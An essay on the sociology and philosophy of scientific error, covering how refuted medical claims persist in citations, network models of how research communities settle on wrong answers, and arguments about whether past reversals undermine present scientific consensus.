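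The successful researchers weren't necessarily irrational, since retraining takes time and familiar work kept up their output. Work on popular topics also gets more citations whether or not it is better, although Bao and colleagues report that popularity doesn't explain their result. They limit their conclusions to fast-moving fields like this one, where researchers publish their main results at conferences and anyone can see which method performs best on a test. It's much harder to see who is right about hormones and heart disease.

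### Very large fields

Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a field's growth can hinder new ideas. They analysed citations among 90 million papers and found that in years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited by gradually attracting attention. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on well-known work.

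This explanation has some support. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) used a simulation to show that rapid growth alone could produce stagnation. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than 50 years in the field blames similar problems on a flood of information, and notes that most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as 50 years ago.

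But a field can have a stable list of famous papers without being stuck on a false belief. Researchers may keep citing an old paper because it introduced a method that still works. *The Gerontocratization of Science* also found that papers now collect more citations in their first two years than they used to, so researchers still notice new work. Chu and Evans relied partly on the disruption index too. Their results suggest that a correct challenge could be overlooked in a crowded field, but they don't show how often that happens.

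### Watching agreement form

In Shwed and Bearman's citation maps, rival camps become less distinct as a dispute ends. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, Shwed and Bearman mapped settled claims and two that were still in dispute at the time: that mobile phones cause cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

Shwed and Bearman describe three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which scientists quickly turned answers into new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, repeatedly returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field. A dispute can therefore continue in public, and even in journals, long after specialists have stopped disagreeing.

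The maps need careful interpretation. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* applied a similar method to two HIV/AIDS journals and found that research communities became more separate between 1988 and 2008. Specialisation could explain this, since virologists and social scientists can ignore each other's papers without disagreeing. The measured separation also dropped sharply in the late 1990s, just after the journals began labelling papers by discipline. A reader who didn't know about the labels might have mistaken the drop for a new consensus.

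Citation maps also cannot show whether specialists agree for good reasons. A map of ulcer research in 1970 would probably have shown broad agreement that acid caused ulcers.

### How long refuted claims survive

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed what happened after trials contradicted a popular claim. In 1993, two cohort studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40% less heart disease. In 2000, a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05 (0.95–1.16) for heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By 2005, a meta-analysis had linked high doses to a slightly higher risk of death.

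Tatsioni and colleagues sampled a third of the 1997 papers that cited either cohort study, half of those from 2001 and all of those from 2005, and judged whether each paper still favoured vitamin E for the heart. The last column gives estimates, scaled up from these samples, of how many favourable papers appeared each year.

| Year | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable | Estimated number of favourable papers |
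|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% | 123 |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 64 |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 28 |

Five years after the claim about vitamin E was refuted, half of the papers still supported it, as summaries usually report, but the number of supportive papers had fallen by more than three quarters. By 2006 the two vitamin E studies received 20% as many citations as in 1997, compared with 55% for all articles the same journal published in 1993. Many researchers who gave up on vitamin E probably just stopped mentioning it, so the remaining citations overrepresent its supporters.

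Papers that cited HOPE as well as the cohort studies were much less likely to be favourable. This may be because HOPE changed their authors' minds, or because people who already had doubts were more likely to cite it. Support also lasted longer in specialist journals than in general medical ones.

Support for two other claims was more persistent. In 2006, 62.5% of the papers citing an influential 1981 review still favoured beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other plants, for preventing cancer, even though large trials had contradicted that claim at least ten years earlier. Support for estrogen to prevent dementia was similar, at 61.7%, but its main trial results were only two years old. Supporters of estrogen and vitamin E gave reasons why the trials might not apply, such as differences in the participants or the treatment, while the papers that favoured beta-carotene didn't address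 the contrary evidence.

These citations may be weak evidence about medical advice. An author may mention an old finding in an introduction without having checked it recently, and the false claims lasted longest among people who had little reason to look at the trials. By 2007, no guideline recommended vitamin E or beta-carotene supplements for these purposes.

### Airborne infection and the five-micrometre rule

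The people who could have corrected a mistake about airborne infection worked in a different discipline. For decades, infection-control guidance divided the particles that people breathe or cough out into two kinds. It classed those larger than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as "droplets", which supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two, and only smaller ones as "aerosols", which could float across a room.

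The physics doesn't support a boundary at 5 micrometres. In still air, a particle that size takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Small particles fall at a speed roughly proportional to the square of their diameter, so a 10-micrometre particle still takes about eight minutes. Particles need to be closer to 100 micrometres to drop within seconds.

Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and colleagues traced the mistake in a 2021 history, *How did we get here: what are droplets and aerosols and how far do they go?* In the 1930s the engineer William Wells had put the line between particles that fall and particles that float at about 100 micrometres. Tuberculosis has to reach deep into the lungs to infect people, and later research showed that particles smaller than about 5 micrometres could get there. Health authorities apparently confused the two numbers and used 5 micrometres as the limit for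 particles that stay in the air.

Aerosol scientists knew that larger particles could float, but few of them wrote infection-control guidance, and doctors had little reason to read their journals. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". That July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO soon accepted that such spread might happen, but didn't clearly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

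WHO's main evidence for droplet transmission was that people mostly caught the virus from someone nearby. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both theories predicted this pattern about equally well, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. Outbreaks in poorly ventilated rooms were more informative. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, one sick singer apparently infected 52 of the other 60 people, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall within two metres.

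The separation between disciplines better explains how the wrong number survived for decades than why WHO responded slowly in 2020. Calling the virus airborne would have implied that health workers everywhere needed high-grade masks, which were scarce, so officials had practical reasons to want more proof.

In 2024 WHO and several public health agencies agreed to call particles of every size "infectious respiratory particles", with no cut-off at 5 micrometres. Their term "transmission through the air" covers both breathing particles in and having them land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. This reversed the size rule, but not the advice that keeping a distance reduces risk.

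### Which explanations have measured support

The strongest evidence is that losing a dominant scientist lets outsiders into a field. Azoulay and colleagues compared fields that lost a star with similar fields that didn't, so confounding is a much less likely explanation for their result than for a correlation between age and citations. There is only suggestive evidence that dominant scientists or their allies actively block rivals.

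New evidence also changes opinion, though unevenly. Support for vitamin E fell after the trials, and most ulcer specialists changed their minds within about a decade of the first relapse studies. Both changes happened too quickly for deaths and retirements to explain much of them.

The evidence that new instruments start reversals comes from case histories. Endoscopes, clean laboratories and graphics processors each let researchers see or do something their predecessors couldn't, but none of these publication studies measures how often a new instrument starts a reversal. Planck's claim that a new theory is accepted only after its opponents die has the least support, because many opponents changed their minds and others stopped writing about the subject.

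## Models of how a research community settles on a wrong answer

Philosophers and economists can simulate a research community thousands of times on a computer to study how sharing fewer results or having different funders might affect its conclusions. Nobody can rerun a real field's history to find out. In these simulations, the community sometimes agrees on the wrong answer even when every scientist is honest and reasons well.

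### Zollman's model

Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old method and a new one. They know how often the old method works, so using it again teaches them nothing about which is better. They don't know whether the new one works more often or less often. The model repeats four steps:

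1. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better.
2. Those who use the new method record how often it succeeds.
3. Scientists share their results with their neighbours, the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Everyone updates their opinion by Bayes' rule.

A run ends when every scientist has gone back to the old method, or when all of them are practically certain that the new one is better.

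Suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 55%. A scientist starts with a flat prior, which means treating every possible success rate for the new treatment as equally likely, and tries it on ten patients. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives a simple estimate:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (patients + 2)

Four successes give an estimate of 5/12, or 42%. The scientist therefore goes back to the old treatment after four or fewer successes. This has about a 26% chance of happening, even though the new treatment is better.

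In Zollman's model, a scientist who is too pessimistic about a new treatment stops using it, and so collects no more data that could reveal the mistake. A scientist who is too optimistic keeps using it and eventually learns from the results. The community therefore always finds out if the new treatment is worse, but it can permanently abandon one that is better.

### How shared results can mislead everyone

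Now suppose three scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. If they work in isolation, the chance that all three give up is 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, or less than 2%. If they share everything, they all judge from the same 30 patients and all give up if the treatment works for 14 or fewer, which has a 23% chance of happening. Sharing makes each scientist slightly less likely to be wrong, but if one is wrong they all are, and nobody is left to test the treatment.

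Complete isolation doesn't work either. There is a 60% chance that at least one of the three scientists gives up, and that person would need some contact with colleagues to learn that they were getting better results.

Zollman compared three kinds of network with up to about ten scientists. In a ring, each scientist hears from two neighbours; a wheel is a ring plus one member in contact with everybody; and in a complete network, everybody hears from everybody. The ring found the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections also tended to be slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people, so others keep testing. When only one person was still testing the new method, that person was almost three times as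 likely to stop in the next round in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable sparse one.

Stubbornness can also keep researchers from abandoning a method. In one of Zollman's examples, four researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it, and both get mildly discouraging results. After they share these results, all four put the chance below 50%, and no one tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the chance at about 56% and run another test. A researcher with a firmer initial opinion would have continued even after hearing both results.

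Combining the two remedies can backfire, because stubborn scientists who hear little from one another may go on disagreeing long after the evidence is clear, and in medicine that delay harms patients. Diversity of effort is useful only until the community has enough evidence to choose, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that maintain it can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

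### How often this is likely to happen

In Zollman's original simulations, the new method worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 tests a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Sparse networks helped only on hard problems, with few scientists, small studies and nearly equal methods.

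Even then, a small gain in reliability could take far longer to achieve. In a community of 100 scientists with the original 0.1-point difference, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than restricting communication, such as having some scientists keep exploring both options, or setting a minimum amount of data a community needs before it rejects a theory. In the example of the 55% treatment, requiring 400 patients instead of ten would cut the chance of wrongly giving up on it from 26% to about 2%, without restricting communication. *The mix matters* reaches the compatible conclusion that moving towards colleagues' opinions harms a community of scientists only when all its members pursue whatever looks best at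 the moment.

The model's main historical example is also in doubt. Philosophers used to say that Palmer's 1954 study spread so widely that it ended research on stomach bacteria, but a text analysis by Radomski and colleagues suggests that most researchers had already lost interest. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. A suitable case would be a community that pursued the better idea, then dropped it mainly because of the spread of misleading results rather than dogma. Such a community usually splits and argues instead of dropping the idea. Wide circulation also brings a flawed study to more people who might notice the flaw.

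The ulcer case fits the model poorly for another reason. Zollman's scientists go wrong through bad luck, which more data can correct, but a larger study would not have fixed Palmer's mistake, which came from using the wrong stain. Once researchers tested antibiotics properly, the difference in relapses was so large that the problem was easy by the model's standards. The longest-lasting errors in medicine often come from a flaw that many studies share, as with hormones and heart disease. Correcting them requires people who use different methods, which is a better argument for diverse research than the danger of an unlucky streak.

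### Industry and selective evidence

In Zollman's model, scientists share all their results with their neighbours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds policy makers, who do no research but hear from some of the scientists. It also adds a propagandist, who sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the better method look worse. Their example was the US tobacco industry, whose research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet in 1954 that emphasised studies favourable to the industry.

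Under many conditions in this model, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite, even though nobody faked data. Policy makers did better if they listened to more scientists, or if the studies were large and so rarely misleading. Adding scientists often made matters worse, because each policy maker still listened to the same number while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. Slow agreement, which can protect Zollman's scientists from error, could also give the propagandist more time.

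A company can also run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. Suppose it wants to discredit the treatment that works 55% of the time and can afford to test 1,000 patients. One large trial would almost certainly show a success rate above 50%. But if the company runs 100 trials with ten patients each, about 26 of them will have four or fewer successes. Someone who saw only those 26 would conclude that the treatment works for about 35% of patients.

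The policy makers in this model treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, and they count a result twice if they hear it from two people. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained. Real officials can discount what an interested party sends them, although they rarely know how much that party left out.

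Journalists can accidentally produce a milder version of the same problem. In a variant of the model, policy makers hear only from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, which slows their acceptance of the better theory. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to give controversial subjects balanced coverage, and the tobacco industry used the rule to get its research on the air.

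Industry money can mislead the scientists too. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes research on drugs that doctors prescribed for irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent heart attacks. A group at Harvard judged such drugs by whether patients died. Others, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, a surrogate that takes days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies preferred to fund the second group. Its members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure gradually became standard. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and one estimate is that they caused tens of thousands of deaths or more.

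Morganroth held the same views before working with industry, so the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Kehoe's position in lead research was more extreme, because one industry funded nearly the whole field.

To show that selection alone could have this effect, Holman and Bruner gave each simulated scientist a slightly different way of measuring success. A company funded those whose measure made its drug look better, which let them run more experiments, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive scientists. Even modest funding made the community less likely to reach the truth. Independent funding made the problem worse if it went to the most productive researchers, because industry had helped make them productive.

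This complicates the case for diversity. The company would have had nobody to select if all the scientists had used the same sound measure, but nobody would have discovered the problem if they had all used the same bad one. A better safeguard is for public funders to ignore company-funded work when they judge a researcher's productivity, and to pay for the slow trials that companies avoid.

### Camps that stop trusting each other

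Scientists can also see all the evidence and still fail to agree. In the model of O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, everyone hears every result, but they trust a colleague's results less if that colleague's opinion is far from their own. They update by a variant of Bayes' rule:

new opinion = t × (opinion if the result is real) + (1 − t) × (opinion if it is not)

Here t is the probability that the reported result is real, as judged by the scientist who hears it. The further apart the two opinions are, the lower t is, down to a minimum equal to the probability the scientist gave such a result before hearing the report. At that minimum, the report has no effect.

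Suppose a new theory is correct, but one scientist gives it a 60% chance of being right and another gives it 30%. A favourable result might move them to 88% and 45%. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the sceptic will trust the next result less. If this continues, the sceptic will eventually ignore new results altogether.

Across all the settings tested, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the wrong answer and 50% in lasting disagreement. These shares depend on the settings, and a run counted as lasting disagreement even if there was only one holdout. When trust fell too slowly to create permanent camps, agreement still took two or three times as long as with full trust.

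O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection often survives a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe much longer ones. Most doctors disagree, and each side thinks the other is incompetent or biased. The model helps explain why such a dispute lasts, but it doesn't imply that both sides are equally likely to be right. Randomised trials have found no benefit from the longer treatment.

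In the model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), stable camps can also form because scientists want to agree with the people around them. Building trust between camps might help when distrust caused the split, but it would do little about conformity. Knowing what would reunite a field therefore requires knowing why it split.

### Information cascades

People often see what others decided but not the evidence behind it, which can lead to what economists call an information cascade. Suppose doctors decide, one after another, whether to adopt a drug that works. Each has private evidence with a 70% chance of pointing the right way, and sees only the choices of the earlier doctors. If the first two both get misleading evidence, they reject the drug. The third then rejects it too, even if their own evidence is favourable, because the two earlier rejections outweigh it. Since the third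 doctor would have rejected the drug either way, that choice adds no information, and the fourth doctor is in the same position.

The first two doctors are both misled 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the series ends in a wrong cascade is therefore 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%, however many doctors follow. If 100 doctors had pooled their evidence, they would almost certainly have reached the right answer.

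*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) notes that cascades can block learning completely, but that mass behaviour can also be fragile. In this example, the agreement of a thousand doctors rests on evidence from two of them, so a small amount of new public evidence could reverse it. People also copy less than the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments cited in *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), many participants trusted their own evidence when they should have followed the others, so their choices gave later participants new information.

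Scientists who publish their data are less vulnerable to cascades than committees that cite one another's conclusions, as some committees did with the 300 mg cholesterol limit. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks (2026)* shows that people can pool information less well when they have more connections, because those who see more of what others do may ignore their own knowledge.

But sharing conclusions can be useful when groups have seen different evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the eighteenth-century dispute between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Half the simulated scientists measured how much gas a burning object took up, which both theories explained, and half measured its change in weight, which favoured oxygen.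 When the groups shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Similarly, doctors and aerosol scientists each knew things about airborne infection that the other group rarely read about.

### Testing the models on people

A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real scientists behave that way. Experiments with human groups give some support to the idea that too much contact can hurt performance on hard problems. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two, from 2008 and 2015, and in the 2008 experiment less connected groups seemed to do better at the more difficult searches. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, varied how teams in a data science competition could communicate,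 and less efficient networks led to better solutions. In an online experiment with 699 people, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) found that participants copied more when the task was hard and the group was large, which made large groups likely to herd when they were uncertain.

In *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems*, 1,620 people tried to solve a murder mystery whose early clues pointed to the wrong answer. Centralised networks did well because the people at the edges stayed fairly independent and were less likely to get stuck on the early answer. In Zollman's simulations, by contrast, adding a central member to the ring made it less reliable. Independence may matter more than the number of connections. How people copy also matters, according to research by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic described in *What Makes Groups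 Successful?* from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

In these data science puzzles, unlike in research, someone who sees a better solution can usually tell that it is better by running it. A doctor, for example, can't tell from ten patients whether a treatment works 55% or 50% of the time. A test closer to research would give volunteers noisy results about an uncertain option, let them stop collecting data, and randomly vary how many other people's results they see.

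Funding agencies could also test the value of diverse research directly. They could list treatments that researchers dropped after a few small, disappointing trials, choose some at random for larger trials, and count how many work.

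## Whether past reversals make present consensus doubtful

Some philosophers conclude from science's past failures that today's accepted theories are probably false too. Leo Tolstoy made a similar argument as early as 1893, writing that, unless his century was an exception, later generations would regard some of its science much as his own generation regarded medieval scholasticism.

### The pessimistic induction

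The best-known modern version of this argument, the pessimistic induction, comes from Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes it as a claim about the past followed by an inference about the present. With the assumption that connects them, it runs:

1. Many past theories were successful for a long time but turned out to be false.
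2. Present theories don't differ from those past theories in any way that makes them much safer.
3. So present theories are probably false too, however successful they are.

Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, for example by explaining many things and making predictions that came true. His list of rejected theories includes the theory that four bodily fluids govern health, the theory that heat is a fluid, and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. The ether is his best example. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's ether theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other unobservable entity physicists had proposed, but physicists now think it doesn't exist.

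Laudan argued against realists, who think that a theory's success is evidence that it is at least roughly true. The ether shows that success doesn't guarantee truth, but success could still be a good sign of it. To show that present theories are probably false, we need to know how often successful theories have failed. Laudan suggested, without counting, that for every highly successful past theory whose central entities we still believe in, there were six whose entities we don't.

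### Counting theories

Laudan's examples are also hand-picked, and most of them date from before the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how Moti Mizrahi tried to improve on this by collecting 124 theories from various sources and drawing 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the 40, had abandoned 15%, and were debating the rest. This sample is fairer, but scientists may yet reject some of the theories they still accept. A similar survey in 1950 would have counted the acid theory of ulcers as accepted.

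Even if Laudan's ratio is right, success could still be an excellent test of truth. Peter Lewis pointed out that most successful theories could be false just because true theories are rare. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones. That gives 20 true successes and 49 false ones, so only 29% of successful theories are true. Now suppose scientists learn more about the world, and 500 of their next 1,000 theories are true. At the same success rates, 500 true theories and 25 false ones succeed, so 95% of successful theories are true. A poor record in the past is therefore compatible with a good one now, though Lewis's argument doesn't establish that scientists have improved this much.

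Ludwig Fahrbach argues that past failures are unrepresentative because most science is recent. The number of papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries, so the rejected theories on lists like Laudan's come from the first 5% or so of all scientific work. Fahrbach adds that the most successful theories have hardly changed in the past 50 to 80 years.

Brad Wray replies that people could have said the same in 1890 or 1950. If output doubles every 20 years, the latest 80 years always contain about 94% of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could therefore have used Fahrbach's argument to defend the ether. The encyclopedia answers that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth at every date, even though Einstein's theory of gravity is clearly less likely to fail than Aristotle's crystal spheres were. That is true, but the reason is the evidence for Einstein's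 theory, not the number of papers. Many papers can also share one flaw, as the studies of hormones and heart disease did.

Some fields have also been much less stable than Fahrbach suggests. Laudan notes that geologists had a successful science of the Earth's structure between about 1920 and 1960 while wrongly believing that the continents didn't move sideways. Doctors changed their minds about ulcers and hormone therapy even later. Fahrbach could reply that these theories were never as successful as the best ones in physics. But then we can infer little about ordinary medical advice from the stability of the best theories.

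### What new theories keep

Scientists often keep the parts of an old theory that made it work. Newton's theory of gravity accounts for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, leaving 43 unexplained. Einstein's theory explains those 43 and gives nearly the same answers as Newton's wherever gravity is weak and objects move slowly. Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light also survived when physicists gave up the ether. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos therefore argue that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that those parts tend to last.

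The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects that the true parts of old theories seem to be the parts that made them work only because of hindsight. Historians use today's theories to identify both, so the two will naturally match. Psillos replies that people can sometimes identify the working parts independently, as Einstein did with Newton's law. This is a good answer for Newton, but it doesn't help much with theories that scientists still hold. Maxwell thought the ether was so well confirmed that he would hardly have picked it as the part to drop.

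The new theory of ulcers also kept a role for acid, but patients had still taken acid-lowering drugs for years instead of a short course of antibiotics. Even when most of a theory survives, advice based on the rest can be badly wrong.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford (2006) proposed another reason for doubt, based mainly on nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of, but they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence at the time supported about equally well. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

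Stanford's argument is about scientists rather than theories, so pointing out that current theories make better predictions doesn't rebut it. He sees no reason to think today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors. Peter Godfrey-Smith and others reply that scientific communities are now much larger and better connected, so they may consider more possibilities even if individuals don't.

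In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that scientific communities have become less adventurous. Wealthy amateurs like Darwin could study what they liked, whereas professionals need their colleagues' approval to get jobs and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies more highly when the studies supported conventional treatments, even though the evidence was equally strong. This is good evidence of a bias against unconventional ideas. But the old system excluded nearly everyone who wasn't rich, and no one has measured which system misses more alternative theories.

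The argument also threatens some claims less than others. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes it as an induction that covers every field and period. But in *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford himself considers it beyond reasonable doubt that fossils are the remains of living things and that bacteria and viruses cause many diseases. He still expects revolutions as deep as past ones, but makes exceptions when the evidence for a particular claim is strong enough.

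Missing alternatives don't explain most of the famous reversals in health and environmental advice, because somebody had already thought of the right answer. Doctors had proposed bacteria as a cause of ulcers long before Marshall and Warren, in 1944 a pathologist had warned against laying babies face down, and in 1925 a New York doctor had wanted leaded gasoline kept off the market. Other experts rejected these ideas, or nobody tested them properly.

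### Vickers's future-proof claims

Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that we can already identify some scientific claims that will last. He counts a claim as future-proof if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and they form a large, international and diverse community. Two of his examples are that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. According to Vickers, no claim that met these conditions has been overturned.

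He relies on agreement because judging the evidence directly is too hard. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* explains that the evidence for such claims is too vast and specialised for any one scientist to master, and that anyone who tried would still see it from a potentially biased perspective.

Critics object that the argument depends heavily on the diversity condition. Nineteenth-century physicists overwhelmingly accepted Newton's mechanics, which later turned out to be only approximately right. Vickers excludes this case because nearly all of those physicists were well-off white men. It's hard to see how a wider mix of physicists would have found the problem sooner, since much of the evidence against Newton's theory came later. If people can decide after every failure that the community wasn't diverse enough, a perfect record isn't very impressive.

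The record is also hard to check, because hardly anyone surveyed scientists in the past. Even in modern surveys, the results depend heavily on the wording. Coda Story reports that a pilot survey about the colour of grass mostly led to philosophical argument. A strict 95% threshold would exclude even the claim that a virus causes COVID-19, which got 93.2% agreement in the later survey by Vickers and his colleagues.

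Still, Vickers's conditions would have prevented many mistakes. In 1979, members of an expert panel disagreed widely about whether dietary cholesterol causes artery disease. Childcare books never agreed that babies should sleep face down, and most climate papers of the 1970s didn't predict cooling. The acid theory of ulcers is a harder case, but many specialists thought ulcers had several causes, so perhaps fewer than 95% of specialists would have called any simple version of the theory a fact. But a doctor who acted only on future-proof claims would have to ignore much useful but less certain evidence.

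### When agreement is evidence

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that consensus deserves trust because of how scientists reach it. No single scientific method guarantees the truth, and individual scientists have biases. But a claim that has survived criticism from people with different backgrounds and assumptions is less likely to reflect the biases of any one group.

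Oreskes examines several cases in which science seems to have failed. Many American geologists rejected continental drift, but geologists elsewhere took it more seriously. Many scientists supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, but prominent geneticists objected to it. She argues that neither was a failure of a real scientific consensus. In 1873 the Boston doctor Edward Clarke claimed that higher education would damage women's reproductive health, and the doctor Mary Putnam Jacobi answered him with evidence from women themselves. Oreskes also criticises doctors for dismissing women's reports that the contraceptive pill made them depressed.

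These cases support her view that a field makes mistakes when it ignores certain people or kinds of evidence. But once the majority turns out to be wrong, it's easier to discover that there was no real consensus. An American in 1940 might not have known to ask South African geologists about continental drift.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller (2013) thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts if they mean the same thing and use the same standards, different kinds of evidence seem to agree, and the experts are socially diverse. By Bayes' rule, agreement is strong evidence for a claim only if the experts would have been much less likely to agree had the claim been false.

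Experts can agree for reasons other than the evidence. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty and worried that physicists would take over the subject. In the Soviet Union, biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories risked being sent to a labour camp, so agreement among Soviet biologists was almost worthless as evidence for those theories.

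Miller also imagines a case in which many kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, and tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. The studies might still be right, but their agreement has another plausible explanation. This is close to what happened with lead, when one industry funded nearly all the research.

Ulcers are a harder test of Miller's conditions. He blames the false consensus partly on drug companies that profited from acid-lowering drugs. But the first of those patented drugs arrived in the 1970s, decades after most doctors had accepted the acid theory, so profits can at most have helped the consensus last. By then, several kinds of evidence had shown that acid was involved, but not that it was the root cause. Varied evidence is reassuring only if it supports the specific claim being made.

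The most useful kind of diversity also depends on the subject. Lead research needed scientists the industry didn't pay, and ulcer research needed microbiologists. Miller argues for diversity in general because it also guards against biases nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a trial guards against unknown confounders. That is a good reason to want a diverse field, but diversity unrelated to the likely source of error is less reassuring.

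### Medical nihilism

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Medical Nihilism* (2018) that we should have low confidence in medical treatments generally. He accepts that some work very well, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes and antibiotics for many infections.

His argument uses Bayes' rule. Most proposed treatments have failed, and few diseases have a simple cause that a drug can remove, so the prior odds that a new treatment works are low. Favourable studies should not raise those odds much, because researchers can choose which outcomes to measure, how to analyse them and what to publish. Companies that sell the treatments also fund much of the research. Studies can therefore easily favour a useless drug, while effective drugs often produce small or inconsistent benefits.

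Suppose 10% of new drugs work, so the prior odds that a drug works are 1 to 9. If favourable results appear for 80% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2. A favourable result therefore raises the odds to only 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

But the conclusion depends on how likely a useless drug is to produce a favourable trial. If strict rules reduce that chance from 40% to 5%, the likelihood ratio is 16, and one favourable trial raises the probability that the drug works to 64%. A second favourable trial, if independent, raises it to about 97%. Stegenga's argument is therefore strong against a drug supported only by a few small, flexible studies, and much weaker against one that has succeeded in several large trials with outcomes chosen in advance.

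"Medical treatments" is also too broad a category. Doubts about treatments with tiny benefits are no reason to doubt antibiotics for ulcers, which prevented most relapses. Even a small benefit can be worth having if the disease is common and the treatment is safe and cheap.

Counts of reversals give Stegenga some support, but mainly for scepticism about disputed treatments, since those are the ones researchers tend to retest.

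Stegenga is not necessarily inconsistent in relying on trials to show that treatments fail while telling people not to trust trials. If most of the pressure on researchers is to find a benefit, a large trial that finds none deserves more trust than a small one that finds the benefit its funder hoped for.

### A field's own record

The pessimistic induction puts the ether and a vaccine in the same group, successful scientific claims. *Small-r realism* (2026) objects that this dismisses the evidence for present theories without examining it. The paper compares scientific reasoning to that of a 20-year-old American, who can expect to live about another 20,319 days. Each morning, this person can conclude that they won't die that day. They'll eventually be wrong, but that is hardly a reason to doubt the conclusion on an ordinary day. Likewise, some well-supported scientific claims will certainly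 fail, but each well-supported claim can still be very likely to be true.

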